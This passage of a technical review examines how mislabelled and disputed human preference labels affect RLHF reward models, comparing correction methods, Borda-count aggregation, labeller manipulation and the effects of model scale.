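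Large differences were rare and occurred mainly on pairs where the annotator had rated one answer far above the other, which seem the least likely to be mislabelled. However, the models also learned which of PRISM's 21 language models people usually preferred, and memorised the cases where someone preferred a less popular one. A mistaken label would often look like one of these exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues did not add known errors to the labels, so we can't tell from their results how many of the memorised exceptions were mistakes.

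Slips are also unlikely to be evenly spread. In the memory study, people repeated their choice less often when they had found an answer only slightly better than when they had found it much better. An overall error rate of 20% could consist of 5% on clear pairs and 35% on close ones. The close pairs would then need 11 times as many comparisons instead of 2.8 times, and a reward model learns fine distinctions from those pairs.

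Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much close pairs matter by flipping 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Flipping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the largest gaps left most of it intact. After the small-gap flips, the smaller of the two reward models tested reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% it reversed after training on completely random labels.

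This test probably exaggerates the harm, because it mislabelled every one of the closest pairs, whereas even annotators who guessed would get about half of them right. An earlier robotics experiment also suggests the opposite. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, flipped only the clearest comparisons in each batch. With a quarter of the labels flipped, three simulated robots achieved 8% to 21% of the performance they reached with the true reward.

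In both experiments an entire class of pairs was mislabelled, which resembles a shared bias more than random error. Milder clustering may do no extra harm. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compared evenly spread errors with two kinds that concentrate on close pairs, and found no significant difference in the resulting policies at the same overall error rate. Clustering still matters for the remedies, because a correction that assumes a single error rate will be too strong for clear pairs and too weak for close ones.

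### How much quality do flipped labels cost?

Gao and colleagues made the reference measurements of how random labelling error affects policies. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as correct labels, flipped between 5% and 50% of them, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on the result. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat the original model on summaries and helpful dialogue.

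Adding ten percentage points of labelling error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The paper's often-quoted finding that a 10-point rise in noise can lower performance by 30 points therefore applies only when the labels are already close to random. At a 45% error rate, the policy still beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50% training made it worse. This pattern fits the arithmetic, since the amount of data required rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A stronger KL penalty did not help, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made performance worse.

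Wu measured the effect on reward models themselves by randomly flipping up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, using one model with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average score gap halved with 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so the larger model did somewhat better than expected.

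Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped and was still above 61% when 30% were flipped. This also follows from the arithmetic, since accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on the size of the gaps between them. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the loss of signal.

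Random labels also let irrelevant features influence the scores. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were flipped, although the resulting labels no longer contained any information about length. In best-of-n selection, the responses selected by the reward model trained on pure noise were no better than chance, yet their scores kept rising with n.

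A stronger model and cleaner data seem to make a reward model tolerate a good deal of label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports tests of Llama-3.1-8B reward models trained on HelpSteer2. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 84.3% without added noise, between 80.8% and 84.6% when noise shifted the labels along the rating scale, and 53.2% when all labels were random. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at 74% or more except when all labels were random, perhaps because safe and unsafe answers are easy to tell apart.

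### Can annotators catch their own slips?

The simplest correction would be to have annotators review their choices. Wu tested whether they would notice an error. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of those cases.

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the other answer as specific and accurate when shown it, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The explanation page displayed only one answer, so people had to rely on memory, and showing both side by side might work better. Still, asking for a written reason apparently does little to guard against misplaced clicks, so most researchers try to correct the errors during training.

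### Corrections that assume one error rate

Label smoothing replaces the certainty that the annotator chose correctly with a softer target. With s as the assumed chance of a wrong label, and the gap as the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser, the loss becomes

smoothed loss = −(1 − s) log σ(gap) − s log σ(−gap)

With s at 0.2, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a score gap of 1.39, where the model gives the label a probability of 80%. A wider gap raises the loss, so smoothing limits how strongly a model can memorise any one label.

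However, smoothing moves the fitted gap further from the true gap, because on average it has the same effect as flipping a further share s of the labels. In the running example, it turns the observed 74% into 64% and lowers the fitted gap from 1.05 to 0.59, while the true gap is 2.20.

The corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues is designed to undo the shrinkage. It combines the ordinary loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label:

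corrected loss = [ (1 − e) × loss(given label) − e × loss(opposite label) ] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the given label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. The given label is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%. Averaging over these two cases cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves exactly the loss for the right label. The method is therefore unbiased, so with enough data it leads to the same scores as clean labels would.

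The correction works only if the developer knows e. The table shows what it makes of an observed preference of 74% under different assumptions.

| Assumed error rate | Recovered preference | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 110% | grows without limit |

The labels alone don't show which row is right. We would expect to observe 74% in favour if 90% of the population were in favour and a fifth of the labels were wrong, or if 74% were in favour and no labels were wrong.

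The unbiased correction also makes memorisation worse. Its subtracted term lets the loss for a single pair fall without limit as the model grows more confident in the given label, right or wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each method adjusts the model. Ordinary DPO adjusts it in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the label. Smoothing subtracts the error rate, e, from that quantity, so the adjustments stop when q reaches 1 − e. The unbiased correction adds e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 at an error rate of 20%, so the adjustments continue even when the model is already certain. Smoothing therefore guards against memorisation, but it shrinks the gaps, which the unbiased correction does not.

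Both corrections work for separately trained reward models and for DPO, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses them as baselines in both settings.

### Searching for the wrong labels

A developer could instead try to find the errors and remove them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which a reward model predicted a clear preference. This did nothing against evenly spread errors, because the remaining pairs contained the same share of them. It helped consistently when errors clustered on close pairs, even though the threshold that worked well discarded more than half the data. However, the predictions came from the same model that defined the correct labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. When OpenAI's summarisation team filtered its data without such a model, its reward models mostly became less accurate.

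Instead of dropping suspect labels, *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every human label that contradicted its trained model, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset. Policies trained with DPO on the flipped labels beat the model they started from more often than policies trained on the original labels did.

R³M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, makes the search part of training. Each pair i gets its own correction term δ, which is added to the score gap:

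P(given label) = σ( gap + δᵢ ), with a penalty of λ × |δᵢ|

The penalty keeps most of the terms at exactly zero. The best value of δ is max(log(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0). If λ is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so δ stays at zero and training proceeds as usual whenever the reward model agrees with the label. If the model instead scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, δ becomes 3 and cancels the difference. The adjustment is then proportional to 0.5, compared with 0.95 without δ. In general, λ caps the influence of any single label.

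Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M can recover the rewards as accurately as training on clean data, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. The guarantee therefore covers a few gross mistakes or malicious labels. It does not cover a constant error rate, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the dataset.

On the original human labels, a version of R³M for DPO beat the starting model 64.1% of the time in dialogue and 62.1% in summarisation, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. Claude 3 Sonnet judged 800 prompts for each task, so differences of this size are close to the margin of error. Simple filtering did slightly better than R³M in summarisation (62.6%) but worse in dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much training.

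Identifying the flipped labels may matter less than limiting their influence. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method that gives suspect comparisons less weight and can also reverse them. In simulations, an aggressive setting reversed 27% to 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut they were, but it estimated the underlying preferences no more accurately than a cautious setting. The method also had a lower relative error than an approach using an outlier term like R³M's, by 0.012 when flips were random and by 0.019 when they depended on features of the answers.

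Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, R³M assigned a correction to 1.2% of pairs, *RLTHF* flipped 25%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that an automatic tool flagged 39% as possibly mislabelled. These figures can't all measure the same thing. Each method counts the labels that are unexpected under its own model, which include close calls and minority preferences as well as mistakes.

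### Letting the error rate vary from pair to pair

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate error rate for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts the rate from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. If q is the model's probability for the given label and ε the estimated error rate for that pair, the loss is

loss = −log( (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) )

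This applies the same flipping formula to the model's prediction. The model predicts what a fallible annotator would choose, so q itself can still match the true preference. After a warm-up that trains the error estimates, training alternates between updating them and updating the policy.

The loss mainly discounts labels that contradict the model. At an ε of 0.2, a label the model gives a 10% probability keeps only 23% of its usual influence, while one it gives a 90% probability keeps 73%. At an ε of 0.5, the label has no influence, and above 0.5 training pushes the model towards the opposite choice.

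In their main test, Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated ratings. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels and tested on clean ones. Accuracy is how often the policy's implicit reward ranks two answers correctly. The win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3 judges the trained model's answer better than the starting model's.

| Method | Accuracy with 0% / 20% / 40% flips | Win rate with 0% / 20% / 40% flips |
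|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 58.6 / 51.9 | 67.0 / 56.4 / 64.4 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 67.2 / 59.0 / 53.9 | 66.7 / 66.1 / 67.1 |
| DPO with the unbiased correction | 70.1 / 61.7 / 47.7 | 65.6 / 54.9 / 57.8 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 69.8 / 70.8 | 66.9 / 66.9 / 69.8 |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell, while the other methods' accuracy approached chance. The policies' win rates differed much less. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate was less than three points above that of label smoothing, and ordinary DPO did almost as well as with clean labels, despite an accuracy near 50%. The benefit was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, where FA-DPO won 68.5% of the time at that noise level and both DPO and label smoothing won 56.1%.

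The test suits FA-DPO because the researchers used a logistic model of the pairs' features to decide which labels to flip, and FA-DPO estimates the errors with a logistic model of some of the same features. Human mistakes are unlikely to be so predictable. The corrections that assume one error rate were not designed for errors like these, whose rate varies from pair to pair.

### Calibrating on a few clean labels

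If we can't estimate the error rate from noisy labels alone, we might be able to with a small set of trusted labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to feedback on single responses, such as likes, rather than preference pairs. Its method allows two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a bad mark, and ν, the chance that a bad one gets a good mark.

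CleanRM first uses a small network to estimate the error rates μ and ν for each response. It uses these rates to convert each noisy mark r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true mark, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). It then uses optimal transport to measure how much the whole collection of responses and estimated marks would have to change to match the clean collection, and trains the network to make that change as small as possible. Finally, it trains the reward model on the unbiased corrected loss, using each response's estimated error rates instead of a single rate e.

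The team set aside 5% of the training labels in three datasets as clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that depended on how another reward model scored the response. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
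| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Estimating a separate rate for each response accounted for more than half of the improvement on two datasets and nearly half on HelpSteer. Several competing methods did better than CleanRM on another measure, mean absolute error. The uncorrected model may also look worse than it would in practice, because the researchers allowed up to 600 passes through the data, with early stopping, whereas developers usually make one. More passes give the model far more opportunity to memorise errors.

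The better reward models produced better policies. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with reward models fitted to the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF data. The trained model's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with TrainRef and 0.79 with CleanRM. The optimiser was the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that the reward model was limiting the policy's safety, at least when the errors were artificial and the researchers knew the correct labels.

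### Estimating who is reliable

When several annotators judge the same pairs, their agreement is another source of information. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's 1979 method for estimating observers' error rates. The adapted method, RGPO, gives each annotator a table of probabilities for choosing the first answer, the second or a tie, given each possible true verdict.

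RGPO starts with a guess at these tables and computes the most probable true verdict for each pair. It then re-estimates every annotator's table as if those verdicts were correct, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of giving the right verdict. RGPO drops the pairs it classes as ties and gives the others more weight in training the more the reliable annotators agree. At the weighting formula's simplest setting, the weighting is fairly mild, with a unanimous pair counting 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.50.

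MultiPref's 227 annotators had an average reliability of 0.65. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RGPO raised DPO's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.1 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.1.

It is doubtful whether these gains come from knowing which annotators are reliable. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote, so it discarded many more contested pairs. Removing the pairs on which annotators were least confident gave half of RGPO's gain, raising the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity, and still saw improvements on most measures.

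### When the error is a minority's taste

All these corrections assume that each comparison has one true label and that a contrary label is a mistake. Huang and colleagues state openly that "a latent true preference exists" for each comparison, but add that it serves as a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the standard pipeline already makes the same assumption, because it treats the combined judgment of annotators who disagree as the true signal.

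Suppose 100 people compare a detailed answer with a concise one. Eighty prefer the detailed answer, 20 prefer the concise one, and nobody makes a mistake. An ordinary reward model fits a score gap of 1.39 between the two answers. If the developer treats the 20 dissenting labels as mistakes and sets the assumed error rate e to 0.2, the unbiased correction estimates that (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, of people prefer the detailed answer, and the score gap grows without limit. Label smoothing with the same e lowers the gap to 0.75, which overstates the minority's share.

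Methods that rate annotators can go further. If the same 20 people prefer the concise answer in every pair, RGPO's tables will record that they choose "concise" whenever the supposed truth is "detailed", so their votes for the concise answer count as evidence for the detailed one. Their reliability scores are also very low, so the pair looks nearly unanimous and gets a high weight. People who differ from the majority only on length lose less influence, but they lose it on every question, including those where they would have caught a factual error. Where RGPO declares a tie, however, the policy doesn't learn the majority's choice.

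How CleanRM corrects labels depends heavily on who supplies the clean ones. Pan and colleagues illustrate feedback noise with two replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They call both appropriate but treat the practical one as the true preference, so an annotator's preference for empathy counts as noise. If the trusted 5% of labels came from people who shared that annotator's taste, the same method would correct towards the empathetic reply instead.

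The experiments can't reveal this problem because they score each method against a single set of correct labels or a single AI judge. A method that suppresses a consistent minority view would look more accurate on such a test. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers among the choices developers must make, and notes that technical reports often give only some of their reasons for such choices, or none.

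## What does a single score do with genuine disagreement?

A reward model that gives each response one score has to merge everyone's judgements into a single ranking. The Bradley–Terry loss determines how it does this, whether or not the developers had a view on it. With this loss, an ordinary reward model fits the same score gap, 1.39, to any 80–20 split, whether the minority merely like concise answers or have far more at stake.

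### Hidden context

The standard account comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the instructions they were following or a passing lapse of attention. If u(A, z) is the value of response A in context z, the reward model learns only from an average over contexts:

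P(A over B) = share of contexts z in which u(A, z) > u(B, z), with ties counting half

In one example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

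Suppose that mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit and the other 20% better off by 10 units. The average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2 units. However, 80% of the labels favor the answer that omits the grant, so the fitted score gap for mentioning it is log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. A policy that mentioned the grant in half its answers before training would mention it afterward in 20% of answers with β at 1, 6% with β at 0.5, and about one in a million with β at 0.1. Raising the minority's benefit from 10 units to 1,000 would change neither the score gap nor these rates.

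The calculation assumes that people always choose the answer that is better for them. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a student who loses 1 unit would still pick the mention 27% of the time, while one who gains 10 would pick it almost always. The mention would then win 42% of comparisons, and the gap would shrink to −0.34. The labels would partly reflect how little the majority cares, but here not enough to reverse the ranking.

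More labels from the same customers would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Giving the reward model the context, for example by including the family's income in the prompt, would help more because the model could then learn a different score for each group.

### The voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen candidate response.

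Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and that each response can take any score, independently of the others. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to a response's score can improve the fit. For every response A, this means that

average over C of σ( r(A) − r(C) ) = average over C of P(A over C)

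where C is a random candidate. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side is the win rate that the reward model predicts for A, and it always rises with A's score. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, and vice versa.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

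| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Three of the five people prefer blue to every other colour, but red gets the highest score. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put red 0.31 above blue, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, when only 40% do.

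This outcome is defensible because nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The classic objection to Borda count is that it favours bland answers.

The influence of green, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. With ten nearly identical shades of green, red would beat blue by 52 to 33, because everyone prefers red to each shade and only three people prefer blue to each shade. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-duplicates in the training data can change how a reward model ranks the other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers must first decide what counts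 as close.

If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the reward model instead tends to rank responses by how many of these head-to-head votes they win, so blue would come first. Majority voting makes matters worse for the college assistant. With three annotators per pair, 90% of the majority labels would go against mentioning the grant, which would widen the gap from −1.39 to −2.15.

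The theorem describes an idealised reward model. In a real one, all the scores come from the same weights, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with a linear scoring formula can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

### When the ranking matches average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a fitted reward model ranks responses by their average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses, follow the same distribution for every response, and can be small. Random slips may come close to meeting these conditions. The college example violates them because the value of mentioning the grant differs by 11 units between the two groups, while the value of leaving it out doesn't vary.

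When the condition fails, a response can lose even when both the majority and the average favor it, as response A does in one of the paper's counterexamples. So the problem is not always that a majority overrules a minority.

| | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
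| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Sixty per cent of people prefer A to B, and A is worth more than twice as much on average. But B has the higher Borda count because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time.

A response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings. It therefore doesn't reflect how much each person gains, since someone who would gain 1,000 units from an answer can only rank it first, as can someone who would gain 1. In one simulation, some options had a high average value but were worthless to half the population. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which places these divisive options, with average values of 0.8 to 1.0, level with uncontroversial ones worth about 0.35 to 0.45.

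A reward model can't always learn which answer has the higher average value from preference labels alone, however it is fitted to them. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is +1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their comparisons look the same, and any method that uses only these comparisons to rank the answers correctly by average value for one population will rank them incorrectly for the other.

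In principle, ratings could reveal the difference, since a least-squares fit to people's true values recovers the average. But real ratings can be unreliable, as the inconsistent scores in PRISM show. The average may also be the wrong target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count at least limits their influence. Liu and colleagues consider choosing the target the central statistical challenge, more than fitting a richer model. The target could be an average, a subgroup's benefit, a personal score or a robust compromise.

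Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose with probability σ(k × difference in value), so a larger k means more consistent choices. If each person supplies one comparison, any method can fall short of the best possible average benefit by a factor of about k/2, which leaves about 40% of the best when k is 5.

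For large k, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice the k/2 limit even without a KL penalty, and it can grow exponentially with k when the policy must stay close to its starting point. DPO has the same limits in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single score with a model of pairwise preferences and seeks a policy that no other policy beats, reaches the k/2 limit. The single score therefore causes some of the worst-case loss, and the labels cause the rest. With only two answers, however, Nash learning also follows the majority, so its policy would not mention the grant either.

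### An incentive to misreport

Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who favour blue claim to prefer green to red. Red's total falls from 7 to 5, and blue wins with 6. An annotator who understood the system could do the same by repeatedly marking down the strongest rival to their favourite kind of answer.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) shows that labellers can also manipulate two methods designed for people with different preferences. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

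Completely removing labellers' incentive to lie can make the outcome much worse for them on average. A strategyproof voting rule, meaning one that never rewards lying, must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, according to a classic theorem. Kleine Buening and colleagues deduce that with ten labellers, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee no more than a tenth of the best achievable average benefit. Their method takes a median of the labellers' estimated preferences, which leaves labellers little to gain from lying under some extra assumptions.

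A paid annotator judging a random sample of pairs has little to gain from such tactics. The risk seems greater when a product learns from its users' votes, because an organised group could coordinate how its members vote.

### What real reward models do with divisive pairs

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data can be used to test how a single score handles disagreement, because the hidden context is known for each label: whether it records the more helpful reply or the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B reward models on the original labels. The criterion could usually be inferred from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the models learned to apply the right criterion to each. A single score can therefore accommodate conflicting standards if the input shows which one applies.

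The researchers then hid the criterion by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite standard. They tested the resulting models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response.

| Labels used for training | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
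| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested how standard reward models handle everyday disagreements, such as those over length and format. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the combined verdict on each pair or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new examples from each dataset. Ideally, the gap between the two responses' scores would be wide where annotators agree and narrow where they are divided. The table gives the average gaps for a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings.

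| Annotators' verdict | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Disagreed | 1.22 |
| Disagreed strongly | 1.34 |

The gap between the two responses' scores for strongly divisive pairs was 85% of the gap for agreed pairs, and much wider than the gap for ties. Training on every annotator's label made the models less decisive on agreed pairs as well as divisive ones, lowering the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence on MultiPref from 79% to 67%, and the authors report that divisive pairs still looked much like agreed ones.

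They also tested whether a narrow gap predicts that people will disagree, using AUROC. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random divisive pair has a narrower gap than a random pair from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The largest model, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, scored lowest.

This failure is in addition to the one in the theorem. A Bradley–Terry model that had learned how people split would score two responses almost equally when people were evenly divided between them. The real models probably miss the split because the features that divide people, such as length and format, also strongly affect scores.

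### Does scale help?

A larger model trained on more data might learn to predict where people disagree. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They treated the answer with more net votes as preferred and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test sets from other sources.

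| Type of test | What the tests contain | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Polished answers that contain errors or miss the point | Loss fell steadily with more data at every model size |
| Objective | Maths, code, knowledge and exact instructions | Loss fell on all six tests at 72 billion parameters, on some at 7 billion and on none at 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Choices by users of Chatbot Arena (a site for comparing chatbots), HelpSteer2's annotators and GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose, with little difference between the two larger models |

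The paper's main explanation is style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy then rose on the pairs where the shorter answer won and held steady on the others, so it was relying less on length. If a test set's labellers favour length and formatting, a model that stops favouring them will seem to get worse.

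To test this, the team fitted a formula that combined each model's score gap with differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, so that no model would be penalized for ignoring style. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's choices, where it was still slightly behind. More training data still brought no improvement, which the paper describes as an open question. On HelpSteer2, the adjustment hardly changed the results, yet scale didn't help there either. Style therefore explains part of why larger models didn't do better, but not why more data didn't help.

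The authors suspect that the preferences in their training data conflict in other ways too with those in the subjective tests. That would fit the theory, since more StackExchange votes give a better estimate of what StackExchange voters like, and Arena users may like something else.

In another of their experiments, the result depended heavily on the judge. They used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses, then rated the chosen responses on two AI-judged benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, the choices kept improving until the reward model had been trained on 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions call only for the best output, the largest model's choices were best after 0.6 million pairs.

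The extra training helped more once the model was also fine-tuned on ordinary preference datasets. With 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs for fine-tuning, starting from WorldPM raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Arena users' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 pairs from another collection, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%. Model size also had a modest effect. Without WorldPM, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 66.2% after fine-tuning on the same 800,000 pairs, compared with 68.1% for the larger model.

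Disagreement between annotators limits these scores. If two annotators agree on 72% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual's label between 72% and 83% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread across pairs. Most of the results above are below 72%, so reward models could probably still get better at predicting what most people prefer.

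Later work also finds that general improvements carry over poorly to subjective tasks. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) compares seven reward models. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on everyday subjective tasks. The seven included an 8-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) series that beat 70-billion-parameter models on general benchmarks thanks to carefully curated preference data.

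*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, gives similar results for much larger models. A model with 235 billion parameters chose correctly on 69.8% of pairs, only three percentage points more than one with 7 billion. The best single-score reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0%.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored below 76% in each of the three subject areas. In the InternLM2 family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model clearly beat the 1.8-billion one, but it also beat the 20-billion one by 3 to 8 points in every area. The benchmark's oracle, a reference for the best achievable result, was almost perfect, so unpredictable labels can't explain the low scores. Newer models may do better, but even a larger reward model can't infer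 whether a student needs a grant if nothing in the conversation indicates it.

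## Can a reward model represent disagreement instead of averaging it away?

Much of the disagreement between annotators is lost before training begins. When several people judge the same pair of responses, developers can take the majority vote, keep only the pairs on which everyone agreed, or keep every vote. Suppose three of four annotators prefer B to A. A majority vote labels B the winner, and a unanimity filter discards the pair. Keeping every vote gives a soft label, a training target of 75% for B instead of 100%.

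### Majority votes, unanimous pairs and soft labels

The Bradley–Terry loss needs only a small change to use soft labels. If p is the share of annotators who prefer B, the loss is

loss = −p log σ( r(x, B) − r(x, A) ) − (1 − p) log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

When p is 0.75, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.10. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, as it would for a unanimous pair. Training on each vote separately has the same effect as a soft label if every pair has the same number of votes. Training on one randomly chosen vote per pair also favors the same scores on average, but with more noise.

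Nie and colleagues compared these options for Meta's chat characters. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the labels. One kind of model scored each reply separately, as usual, and the other took both replies as input and predicted which was more engaging. The table shows how often each model predicted the verdict on unanimous pairs and how often it predicted one annotator's vote on both unanimous and split pairs.

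| Training labels | Separate scores: unanimous pairs / single votes | Joint reading: unanimous pairs / single votes |
|---|---|---|
| None of this data | 66.8% / 59.0% | 67.1% / 59.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% / 59.0% | 72.9% / 60.6% |
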